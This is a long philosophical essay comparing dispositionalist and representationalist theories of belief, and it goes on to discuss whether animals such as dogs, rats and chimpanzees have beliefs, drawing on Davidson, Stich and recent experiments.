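Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's clearest example is a 1956 card-sorting study by Bruner and colleagues. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups had to pick out the same 26 cards. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, people in the second group recognise a spade as a spade and must then work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart, and negation takes extra effort. A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed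 to sort quickly and the other slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

These experiments give good reason to think that structured representations help explain what believers do, but they don't yet show that the representations *are* the beliefs. In the lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig asks students whether the data show this or only that representations are part of the mechanism underlying belief. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel takes the second view. He compares his critics to someone who insists that an extravert must have an inner switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing inside her would explain her sociable behaviour. Something inside her does explain it, but "extravert" isn't a name for that thing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if the best explanation of the central features of belief involves representations,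 then belief consists in having them.

### What a stereotype leaves out

Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's stereotypes with those for natural kinds. The stereotype of a tiger includes orange fur and black stripes. An albino tiger doesn't match it well but is still a tiger, because it has the underlying nature that normally produces the stripes. If the stereotype for a belief worked like this, something would have to underlie it, and Schwitzgebel wants to avoid that commitment. They ask what the belief could otherwise be in someone who departs from the stereotype.

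Moore and Botterill give the example of a person who discovers beer in the fridge and immediately throws it out. Schwitzgebel would treat her dislike of alcohol as an excuse, like the bomb that keeps Joe silent. Moore and Botterill think that she and Joe simply have the same information and different tastes, although Schwitzgebel could reply that both would be surprised to find the fridge empty.

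Moore and Botterill don't think that all this information is stored as sentences. People know what rosemary smells like and what a friend's face looks like, but they couldn't put everything they know into a description. They also notice a foreign accent within seconds, using information about how words sound that most of them couldn't state. Other beliefs may be more like maps. For Moore and Botterill, a belief is a representation, in any format, that has the right sort of influence on what a person does, thinks and feels.

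### Two contradictory beliefs at once

Schwitzgebel argued that in-between cases are a problem for representationalists because a sentence is either in the Belief Box or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the Belief Box metaphor distinguishes belief from other attitudes and implies nothing about how memory is organised. They think people store their beliefs in many separate *fragments*, which can contradict each other. David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He believed that a street and a nearby railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he didn't bring them together.

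They treat Juliet, the professor who underrates her Black students, in the same way. She has an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and a racist belief in another, which affects her quick reactions. On their account, Geraldine, who denies that her son smokes marijuana but suspects it at night, believes both that he does and that he doesn't, even while she is at work and not thinking about him. They also use these two beliefs to explain why she criticises her friend's parenting. Talk of teenagers and drugs activates both, which is unpleasant, and condemning someone else relieves the feeling.

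Other cases depend on the difference between storing a belief and having *access* to it. Someone who can no longer recall an old friend's surname but can pick it out from a list still has it stored. Access comes in degrees, because a representation may be available to more or fewer mental systems, more or less quickly, and with more or less prompting.

Moore and Botterill accept that the forgotten name is a case of fading access, and that Antonio, who is a theist in church but not in the seminar room, has contradictory beliefs. But they put Juliet in a third group, along with Ben, who drives to the closed bridge. They think Juliet and Ben each have a conscious belief that conflicts with a state of a lower-level system. They compare this with *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they can't see an object but still walk round it. Moore and Botterill doubt that the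 lower-level state is the same kind of thing as a conscious belief. So representationalists can agree about which representations Juliet has and still disagree about whether she has a racist belief. To settle that, they have to decide which uses of a representation matter, and this is similar to deciding which dispositions matter.

Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can fully hold two contradictory beliefs, just as nobody can be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert. He adds that we learn little from hearing that Juliet believes both until we know when she acts on each, and by then we have a description of her dispositions. He would accept that she has contradictory *representations* if there were good evidence for them.

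There could be evidence that Juliet has two separately stored beliefs. If she does, it should be possible to change one without the other. A new study might make her more convinced of racial equality without affecting her grading, while a year of teaching outstanding Black students might improve her grading without affecting her arguments. If her reactions fell into two groups like this, and each group changed as a unit, that would support the idea of two stored beliefs, because a bare list of her dispositions gives no reason to expect this pattern.

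Mandelbaum attributes beliefs much more readily than most people would. He holds that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it, and you keep believing it even after you reject it as absurd, because you have stored the representation and it has begun to influence your thinking. On his view, you also believe that dogs are not made of paper. He and Quilty-Dunn accept that their theory will often conflict with everyday judgments about belief, and they trust the science over those judgments.

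### Schwitzgebel's target

Schwitzgebel's chapter "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!" appeared in its final form in 2026. It attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. In an excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he lists four theses. His main example is Cynthia, who believes that there is beer in her fridge and gets up from the couch to fetch one. Applied to her, the theses are roughly these:

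- *Presence*: she has a representation in her mind with the content that there is beer in the fridge.
- *Discreteness*: apart from brief or rare exceptions, this representation is either there or not there, and never 23 per cent there.
- *Kinematics*: she gets up because the representation interacts with her desire for a beer, and it does so because of its content, or because of some structural feature that goes with that content.
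- *Specificity*: certain particular representations made her get up, and other closely related ones did not.

Schwitzgebel argues that these theses lead to three problems, which he calls causal specification, tacit belief and indiscrete belief.

### Causal specification

Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap bottles in the usual place, and so on. Schwitzgebel estimates that if there are nine such features, including brand, number and location, and ten ways to describe each, she has a billion (10⁹) beliefs about the beer. According to Specificity, some exact set of these beliefs made her stand up. The number of possible sets with at least one member is 2ⁿ − 1 for *n* representations. Three representations give 7 possible sets, and a billion give a number of sets with about 300 million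 digits.

Schwitzgebel finds it absurd to suppose that exactly one of these sets is right. If a friend said that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, it would be silly to examine her brain and reply, "No, it was because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the door." He compares this with the First World War, which had causes, though no single sentence states them exactly.

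A representationalist can reply that Cynthia hasn't stored anything like a billion representations. If she has stored only three, it isn't absurd to ask which of the seven possible combinations was active. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that she holds nearly all of her beliefs about the beer without having stored them, which raises the problem of tacit belief.

It can also matter which belief someone acted on. Suppose a juror believes both that the fingerprints match and that the defendant looks like a criminal. Whether her verdict was reasonable depends on which belief she relied on. According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, Piotr Kozak argues that beliefs must be distinct inner causes, because otherwise we couldn't explain why standards of rationality apply to what people do. The juror example shows that people need to distinguish some beliefs as causes. But they can often do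 so by asking whether she would have convicted without the fingerprints, which is a question about her dispositions. They never need distinctions as fine as the one between beer and Lucky Lager.

Another reply is that Cynthia has one detailed representation of the fridge, like a labelled map, and that all the sentences about beer are rough descriptions of it. Schwitzgebel objects that a map contains more than its owner believes. If three points on it form a triangle, the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this. Nobody could attend to the whole map at once, so it would still be unclear which parts were active when Cynthia stood up. It is also unclear where the map would end, since Cynthia has beliefs about the ketchup beside the beer, the table near the fridge, and the Ikea thirty miles away where someone bought the table.

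### Tacit belief

If Cynthia thinks there are a few beers in the fridge, she presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on for ever. Daniel Dennett gave a similar example: most people believe that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although they have never thought about it. To account for such beliefs, representationalists distinguish *core* beliefs, which people have stored, from *tacit* beliefs, which they can quickly derive from the core ones. If Cynthia has stored that four bottles of Lucky Lager are in the fridge door, and that Lucky Lager is a beer, she can quickly derive that there is beer in the fridge.

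Schwitzgebel points out that storing even 1 per cent of a billion beliefs would require ten million representations for one small set of facts. Almost all belief would therefore be tacit, and Presence would hold only for a few exceptions. He also thinks that "quickly derivable" covers too much. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But until they have done the sum, most people don't believe it and are only disposed to *come* to believe it.

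Contradictions make this worse. Suppose someone has stored both P and not-P, and let Q be the claim that the moon is made of cheese. From P it follows that P or Q is true. Since not-P rules out P, Q follows. The derivation is short and works for any Q, so a person who has stored one contradiction would tacitly believe everything. This is awkward for philosophers who think people often store contradictions.

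Representationalists can answer by counting as tacit beliefs only what a person would in fact derive easily, given how her mind works. If her contradictory beliefs are in separate fragments, she doesn't bring them together, and even if she did, she would be unlikely to conclude anything about the moon. However, this definition relies on her dispositions to draw inferences, so for most of her beliefs it comes close to dispositionalism.

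Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply more boldly that people literally believe only what they have stored, and that experiments can reveal what they have stored. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should agree more quickly that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127, because the second judgment requires an inference. They add that speed isn't an infallible guide, since retrieving an old password may take longer than working out that there have been fewer presidents called Bush than atoms in the universe.

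Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate the time an inference takes from the time it takes to understand the words. A better design might help: teach half the participants that a fridge contains Lucky Lager and the other half that it contains beer, then ask both groups the same questions about each. The wording would be equally hard for both groups, so any difference between them would depend on what they had learned. But this would test memory for a recently learned fact. It would be much harder to find out in what form Cynthia stores what she has known about her own kitchen for years.

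### Indiscrete belief

Ludwig summarises the chapter's example of a student who gradually forgets, over decades, that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated the philosopher Gaozi. A representationalist can say that she still has the representation and is only losing access to it. Schwitzgebel replies that if people ever lose representations, this one must disappear at some moment, and nothing in her gradual forgetting suggests when. He also finds it hard to accept that someone who sincerely says she has no idea, and can hardly ever recall the fact, still believes it because a trace remains.

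He makes the same point about the range of people between a committed white supremacist and a committed egalitarian, which has no obvious place where people stop holding a racist belief.

The two sides also have different expectations about children. Developmental psychologists disagree, for example, about when children learn that other people can have false beliefs. Some reject the harder tests because they put the age too late, and others reject the easier ones because they put it too early. If each child stores the information at a particular age, some of these tests must be wrong. A dispositionalist would expect equally good tests to give different ages, because the child acquires the dispositions one by one over months or years. But a representationalist can also explain the different results, if a child stores the information early and only gradually becomes able to use it.

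Moore and Botterill give up Discreteness. They don't think representationalists need a rule for how widely a person must be able to use a representation before she believes what it represents. Nor does the idea of a representation require a sharp boundary. An old photograph can fade until nobody can say whether it is still a picture of someone's grandmother. Rowbottom (2021) argues in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief* that even a view like Fodor's can allow for degrees of belief if it also appeals to dispositions.

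Schwitzgebel gives a general response to these modest versions in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). If representationalists say that someone has a stored representation whenever she has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they make specific claims about how the mind stores information, they risk being wrong about the brain, and he suspects they are.

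Moore and Botterill seem to fall between these options. They claim that something carries the information and causes the various reactions, but they don't specify its format. This claim could turn out to be false. If one inner state helps cause Cynthia to mention the beer, fetch it and feel surprised when it is missing, then disrupting that state should affect all three reactions. If three unrelated mechanisms are responsible, it should be possible to disrupt each one separately. The three problems therefore count heavily against the view that each belief people attribute to each other matches its own stored sentence, but much less against the general idea that believers have inner representations.

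### Two things called "belief"

The two sides may be describing different things. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes *attitudes of belief*, which ordinary people attribute to each other and to animals, from *cognitive states of belief*, which some cognitive scientists think are working parts of the mind. He compares attitudes of belief to colours. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different observers, so many philosophers conclude that colour depends on a relation to observers. Curry argues that, similarly, the same attitude of belief can accompany different cognitive states, and the same cognitive state can accompany different attitudes. He suggests elsewhere that Schwitzgebel may be right about attitudes of belief and Mandelbaum about cognitive states.

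Schwitzgebel agrees with much of this, but he wishes that Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn would call the inner states they describe something other than "belief", because philosophers who use one word for two things will misunderstand each other. He thinks "belief" should refer to the surface pattern, since that is what most people care about. Curry would distinguish the surface pattern from the inner states even if cognitive scientists proved the representationalists completely right.

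Schwitzgebel has been less consistent about what he would do in that case. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found the structure that people have when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. By 2022 he thought the discovery would weaken his argument for using the word "belief" his way but might not destroy it. The later position fits better with the rest of his view, because if belief is a surface pattern, finding out what produces it in people shouldn't change what belief is.

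### Unfamiliar minds

Schwitzgebel illustrates the disagreement with an imagined alien, Alpha-1, which talks, acts, thinks and feels just like someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. Nobody knows how its mind works. As with the alien that loathed plaid dungarees, he would call Alpha-1 a believer whatever was inside it, and he would say the same about a machine with all these dispositions, including the experiences.

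An industrial-strength representationalist would have to wait for scientists to open up Alpha-1 before deciding whether it had a belief. If they found no stored representation with the right content, he would conclude that it had only something resembling a belief. Moore and Botterill would presumably expect the scientists to find some representation, perhaps in a format unlike any in a human brain, because the same information affects what Alpha-1 says, does and feels. They would disagree with Schwitzgebel about whether Alpha-1 had a belief only if the scientists found none. On Curry's proposal, Alpha-1 would then have the attitude of belief without the cognitive state.

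Psychofunctionalism may also imply that aliens that reason better than we do lack beliefs. Suppose another alien resembled Alpha-1 but never felt dissonance, and would rate a boring task as boring whether it had received $1 or $20 for praising it. If the laws of human psychology define belief, including the laws of dissonance, this alien seems to have no beliefs, although its opinions would follow the evidence more closely than ours. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could avoid this by saying that only the broadest laws define belief, or that their theory covers only human belief. Either way, we would learn less from the dissonance experiments about what belief is in general.

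The reverse case is a machine built like a human mind, if Fodor is right about human minds, but with very different dispositions. Suppose the robot that stores the sentence about water develops a fault and can never retrieve the sentence again. Both sides can agree that it no longer believes that water is H2O, since representationalists also require the sentence to be available for use. Now suppose that one small system can still retrieve it. The robot picks out the correct model of a water molecule from a tray, but when asked about the formula, it says it has no idea, and it never uses the fact in planning or conversation. An industrial-strength representationalist would say that the robot believes that water is H2O but usually fails to retrieve the belief. Schwitzgebel would call it an in-between case at best, because the robot has so little of the pattern. Moore and Botterill could say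 that it has the representation and leave open whether the robot as a whole believes anything about water. Schwitzgebel's description would be more useful to a student who wants help with chemistry, but an engineer repairing the robot needs to know that the sentence is still there, because then she only has to fix a connection rather than teach the robot chemistry.

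## Whether animals without language have beliefs

In the 1970s, the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this. It stops at the oak, puts its front paws on the trunk and barks up into the branches. Malcolm pointed out that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

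The imagined aliens talk just like human believers, so the only doubt is about what is inside them. Malcolm's dog goes where someone who thought the cat was in the oak would go, but it can't say what it thinks, and it is unclear what else it would conclude. Malcolm accepted that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but denied that it *has the thought* that the cat did, because he took having a thought to require language. Donald Davidson went further and argued that a creature without language doesn't think anything at all.

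### Davidson's argument

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes when we say it believes that the cat is in the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, a person who doesn't know its age could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight. With the dog, nothing seems to determine which description of its belief is correct.

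Davidson also held that nobody can have just one belief about a tree. A belief is about trees because of its place among many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he questioned whether some ancient people believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that it is a large, cool body circling a hot star, they may not have been thinking about the earth at all. "Too much mistake simply blurs the focus," he wrote. Having too few beliefs would also blur it, and a dog presumably has very few about trees.

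His main argument doesn't depend on what the dog knows about trees. It has three premises:

1. A creature can hope, fear, want or think something only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs, and no hopes, fears or desires either.

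Davidson uses an example about surprise to support the premise that a believer needs the concept of belief. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, feels for it and finds nothing. He is surprised, but he wouldn't have been if he had had no opinion about the coin. Davidson concludes that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and that noticing this means having a belief about a belief. Davidson also thinks every believer must be capable of such surprise.

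Truth links the concept of belief to language. To understand what a belief is, one has to understand that it can be false, and therefore that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks. Davidson thought people get this idea by communicating, when two of them respond to the same object and find that they disagree about it, but he admitted he couldn't prove that this was the only way.

The step about surprise in Davidson's argument is doubtful. If the cat yowls from the maple, the dog may stop barking, stare and run across. It expected a cat above its head and is reacting to finding one somewhere else, but it needn't be thinking about its own expectations. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that Davidson's argument works only by shifting between different senses of "the concept of belief". In a thin sense, a creature has the concept if it can register that things are not as it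 took them to be. Believers plausibly do need this, but it isn't obvious that it requires language. In a richer sense, a creature has the concept only if it can think of itself and others as believers. This might well require language, but Roskies finds no clear argument that a creature needs this richer concept to have beliefs.

Some experiments bear on the thin sense. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose between two cups, one of which held food. Sometimes the chimpanzees had seen the experimenter put the food in, and sometimes their view had been blocked. After choosing, they could swap their cup for a smaller but certain reward. They swapped more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. Their behaviour is sensitive to the difference between knowing and guessing, though they needn't be thinking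 "I may be mistaken".

Other experiments bear on the richer sense. Curry describes a 2016 study in which Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films of a person who had a false belief about where an object was. Eye-tracking showed that the apes looked towards the place where the person had last seen the object, as if expecting him to search there. If they were attributing a false belief to him, at least one kind of animal has the concept of belief without language. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested instead that the apes had associated the man's bright green shirt with the object's position when the shirt was last in view. Krupenye's team repeated the study with controls for some features of this explanation. The results weaken Davidson's last premise but don't refute it.

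### Saying what the dog believes

A dog might have beliefs even if nobody could say what they are. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, begins with the case in favour. His dog, Fido, scratches at the door because he believes this will get him a bone. He infers this from two other beliefs, that his master will open the door if he scratches at it and that he can reach the bone if the door is open. This sort of explanation works about as well for dogs as it does for people. Stich thinks it would be remarkable if such explanations were right about us and wrong about dogs, given how much behaviour and evolutionary history we share.

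Suppose a dog, Fido, watches his master bury a meaty bone, then runs out and digs at the spot. It can't be quite right to say he believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard. Fido doesn't know what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear, and would happily chew a plastic bone with the right flavouring. Nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant about bones, and could never learn better, we would hesitate to say he had any beliefs about them.

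David Armstrong suggested that the dog has concepts of its own, which animal psychologists might discover after generations of work. Stich supposes that they succeed completely and find a long list of shapes, textures and organic molecules that make the dog treat something as a bone. He argues that we still couldn't say the dog believes there is an object with all those properties in front of him, because that belief would require knowing a good deal of geometry and chemistry. On Stich's view, we can put someone's belief into words only if he shares a large part of our own network of beliefs.

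We can't express some people's beliefs either. A scientist in the distant future might explain to her students a theory that nobody alive today could state, and it would be perverse to say that she believed nothing. So Stich doesn't conclude that Fido has no beliefs. On whether animals have beliefs, he paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thinks our concept of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content we can express, which normally go together in the people around us. Fido's states have the role but not the expressible content, and the ordinary concept doesn't settle whether the role is enough.

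### Matching part of the stereotype

The son's answer closely resembles Schwitzgebel's in-between belief. Malcolm's dog has some of the dispositions people associate with believing that the cat is in that tree. It looks up, waits, barks at the branches and would presumably chase the cat if it jumped down. But it lacks others, such as the dispositions to say that the cat is there, agree with someone who does, or conclude that the cat is in a plant. Nobody knows how many of the phenomenal dispositions it has, such as the disposition to feel surprised if the branches turn out to be empty.

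Whether to call this a belief then depends on why someone is asking. If the cat's owner wants to know whether it is safe to open the back door, "the dog thinks the cat is in the oak" is a good enough answer. The same description would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the dog can tell oaks from other trees.

People also describe each other's beliefs in terms the believer may not know. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, borrow an example from Schwitzgebel about Davy, who comes home crying after his first day with a new teacher. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. This explains the tears even if Davy hasn't learned the teacher's name. His mother uses the name because her husband will know whom she means. "The cat is in the oak" can likewise pick out the place the dog has in mind without implying that the dog has a concept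 of oaks.

Stich's objection to Armstrong shows the limits of this comparison. We can freely change how we refer to the teacher, but not what we say about her. Suppose that the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If Jones believes the department chairman will audit his class, it doesn't follow that he believes the chairman has seen a panda born in captivity. With the dog, it is doubtful whether any word we use to report its belief, even "in", captures what it believes.

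In Ruth Barcan Marcus's account, the dog believes in a state of affairs. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, then the cat's being in the oak and its being in the oldest tree in sight are arguably the same state of affairs, so we don't need to choose between the two sentences to describe the dog's belief. The account works better for the dog than for Pierre, who thinks London is ugly and Londres isn't. To describe his beliefs, we need to know how he thinks of the city as well as which city it is.

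The dispositional answer solves most of Stich's problem if the aim is to explain and predict what the dog does. A sentence can roughly describe a dog's state, just as "honest" roughly describes someone who lies only about her dating life. Stich would object that we are then measuring the dog by its resemblance to us, and that this is no basis for a science of behaviour. Schwitzgebel could accept this objection, since he defends the word "belief" for its everyday uses.

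It is harder to say whether an animal's belief is true. In Malcolm's scene the cat is in the maple, so the dog is wrong however we word its belief. But suppose the oak holds a stuffed toy that looks and smells like the cat. Then "the cat is up there" is false, but "something that looks and smells like that is up there" is true, and the dog's dispositions may fit both sentences about equally well. A dispositionalist can say that there is no definite answer to whether the dog is right, but this is close to what Stich said.

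### Information that serves more than one purpose

Starzak and Newen think we can find out whether an animal has beliefs without first knowing what it believes. They look for information that the animal can use in more than one way. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest as a fixed response to the smell of oleic acid, though the behavior can look considerate. A belief, by contrast, can lead to different responses because, as Chisholm pointed out, its effects depend on the believer's other beliefs and desires.

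Learning alone isn't enough for belief. The piping plover, which lures predators away by faking a broken wing, can learn that particular people are harmless. But this changes only what triggers the display. The bird has just one response to anything near its nest that it takes for a predator. Starzak and Newen say that its representation of a predator is still *coupled* to a single kind of behaviour, whereas beliefs are *decoupled*.

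Decoupling comes in degrees, and it can vary within one animal. Vervet monkeys escape from each kind of predator in a particular way, but they use what they know about each other's social relations for many purposes. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes such cases as "islands of practical rationality", in which an animal can have reasons for acting in one context that it can't use in another.

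Starzak and Newen's full proposal is that an animal has a belief to the extent that it meets three conditions. First, it has states that carry information and combine with various other states and goals. Second, these states have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects and their properties. Third, the animal takes in new information, groups it with what it already has, and adjusts its states to fit new evidence.

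One of their examples is a rat in a maze with eight arms, which can learn that finding ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They argue that this is more than a routine, because the rat has to combine a type of food, a place and a time, and can quickly learn new combinations. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) gives another example, of birds that hide worms and peanuts. For the first few hours, hungry birds look for the worms, which they prefer. Once the worms have had time to spoil, they go to the peanuts. A bird that just returned to its favourite hiding place would keep going to the worms.

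Starzak and Newen suggest that we should understand a belief attributed to a rat relative to what rats can do, and they do not claim that it is just like a person's. We understand children's beliefs in the same way. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we don't expect her to be able to define "uncle", but we might expect her to start painting him a picture. Starzak and Newen's conditions refer to inner states, so a strict superficialist couldn't accept them as a definition, but could still use flexibility to judge how closely an animal matches the pattern.

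### Believing like a cat

Curry distinguishes attitudes of belief from cognitive states of belief. He thinks we can be confident that animals such as cats have the attitudes, since these only have to fit somebody's model of a believing cat, but that we should stay agnostic about whether they have the cognitive states.

Curry bases this agnosticism on a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1892. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if they can fairly explain it by a lower one. Many later psychologists took this as a ban on talking about animal minds. Curry thinks Morgan meant only that researchers should consider other explanations before accepting the first one that occurs to them, which will usually make the animal seem too human. For example, George Romanes had claimed that dogs have a general idea of "good for eating".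 Morgan replied that a dog need only recognise particular things as good to eat.

A cat might have the same cognitive state that leads people to think it is dinner time, but lack the human ability to think about time itself. Under a demanding model, the cat would then be in between believing and not believing that it is dinner time, even though it had that state. Curry also suggests that lobsters might fit a model of lobster belief without fitting any model that covers several species, and that coral might fit no model at all.

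This explains why people can feel sure that cats have beliefs and still hesitate when a philosopher questions them. But experiments can still count against everyday attributions, as the plover case shows. A model includes claims about what an animal would do in situations its owner has never seen, and often about what the animal thinks and feels.

### Chicks that had to walk away

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, notes that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way round this in 1990. They held that an action shows belief and desire only if experiments reveal that it depends on a belief that the action will bring about a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. So experimenters should vary whether the action works and how much the animal values the outcome, and see whether the behaviour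 changes accordingly.

In an experiment published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger set up a food bowl that chicks could reach only by walking away from it. The bowl moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast. If the bowl was 60 centimetres away and the chick walked 10 centimetres towards it, the bowl retreated 20 and was then 70 centimetres away. If the chick backed off 10 centimetres instead, the bowl followed by 20 and was then 50 centimetres away. The chicks kept running after the food and got it only about 30 per cent of the time.

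A chick running to a bowl normally seems to want food and to believe that running will get it. Hershberger's result suggests a simpler explanation, that the sight of the bowl makes the chick approach whether or not approaching gets it food. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that getting food 30 per cent of the time might be enough to sustain the belief that approaching works.

*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes records from a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died away because the signal no longer came with food. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, which made it start pecking again. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had been learning what its pecks achieved, getting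 food when it held back should have encouraged it to keep holding back.

This is good evidence that the chick's pecking and approaching don't depend on a belief about what they achieve. The chick may well have other beliefs, such as that the bowl is over there. It has part of the pattern that goes with that belief, but it can't use the bowl's location to get food in an unusual way. Malcolm's dog raises the same doubt, because dogs readily run after cats, and one chase doesn't show whether this dog was acting on a belief about how to catch one.

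### Rats that went off their food

Rats pressing levers do better on the test of desire. In a design that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats press a lever for one kind of food pellet and get another kind free. The experimenters then take the lever away and make some rats ill after they eat the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after they eat the free ones. When the lever returns, pressing it no longer delivers anything. Rats now averse to the pellets they worked for press it less than rats averse to the free ones.

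The rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food, and so showed the disposition to put one piece of information to different uses as their desires change. Habit is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't account for the difference between the groups. If earlier rewards had only strengthened a tendency to press on seeing the lever, with no information about what pressing produces, that tendency should have been equally strong in both groups, because the rats became ill without pressing anything. The habit could weaken once pressing produced a pellet the rats now disliked, but the final test had no pellets.

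Even in rats, the same movement can have different explanations. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing showed the effect, but rats that had earned 500 did not. The heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, much as Ben keeps driving to the closed bridge.

A failed test can also be misleading. Dickinson and Dawson moved rats from hunger to thirst, expecting them to favour the action that had earned them sugar water over the one that had earned them dry pellets. The rats did so only if they had already tried both foods while thirsty. Rats without this experience apparently hadn't learned that sugar water is good for thirst. An experimenter who didn't know this might have concluded that they were acting out of habit. Heyes and Dickinson still insist that some results must be able to count against belief, since otherwise people could say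 that sunflowers turn because they want light and believe it is in that direction.

### Chimpanzees that changed their minds

In October 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published five experiments in *Science* on how chimpanzees weigh evidence, a question the rat experiments barely address. They tested groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In each experiment, the researchers hid food in one of several boxes, gave the animals clues and let them choose. In most, the animals could choose again after a further clue. Seeing food through a window was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one.

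| Experiment | What happened | What the chimpanzees tended to do | Simpler explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A strong clue favoured one box and a weak clue the other, in either order | They switched more often when the weak clue came first | They follow the latest clue, or stick to their first choice |
| 3 | One box had a strong clue, one a weak clue and one none, and the researchers removed the first | They chose the box with the weak clue | They notice only the best clue |
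| 4 | The box with weak evidence rattled again, or they heard another piece of food drop into it | They switched to it more often after the new sound | They count clues, even repeated ones |
| 5 | A discovery explained away the first clue, or left it intact | They switched more often when it explained the clue away | They switch whenever something new appears |

According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports statistics for experiments that match the first, second and fifth. In each, chance alone would produce such a large difference between conditions less than once in a thousand times.

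The fifth experiment is the most informative. A chimpanzee heard a rattle from one box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which wouldn't. The stone removed the reason for choosing that box without giving any new reason to think the food was in the other. In Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, the cognitive scientist Cathal O'Madagain, who wasn't involved, says this experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't. An animal could pass those two just by being more attracted to visible food than to rattles, but to pass the fifth it apparently has to remember why it chose the box.

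Another possible explanation is that chimpanzees find stones more off-putting than leaves. A further test could show them a stone after they had *seen* food in the box. The stone would not undermine that evidence, so a chimpanzee that was weighing its evidence should stay with that box. The abstract reports a similar effect in a visual version, in which the animals discovered that they might have been looking at a picture of an apple. This makes a dislike of stones a less likely explanation.

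Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, thinks the results are very hard to explain unless the chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* also quotes Christopher Krupenye, who agrees about reflection but doesn't know what form the animals' thoughts take, since they may think mainly in pictures. On a dispositional account, revising their choices in the right way is enough for belief. Keeping track of where a clue came from doesn't obviously require thinking about one's own beliefs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that chimpanzees have beliefs than that they have a concept of belief.

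Apes respond less consistently to evidence from others. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) used lenses that made the larger of two rewards look smaller from another side. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, apes and five-year-old children who saw this conflicting view peeked into the boxes before making a final choice. When a partner chose differently, the children checked again but the chimpanzees didn't. According to the 2026 abstract, chimpanzees did take account of a competitor's choice when they could see that the competitor had better evidence, though the result was only just significant.

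Dogs have done worse on a related test. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one person always indicated where a reward was, and another was right only half the time. Dogs, pigs and two-year-old children didn't learn to trust the second person less. This may show that they don't track the reasons for their beliefs as chimpanzees do, or only that judging people's reliability is a harder task. Few people would conclude from this result that two-year-olds lack beliefs.

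### What brings an animal closer to a clear case
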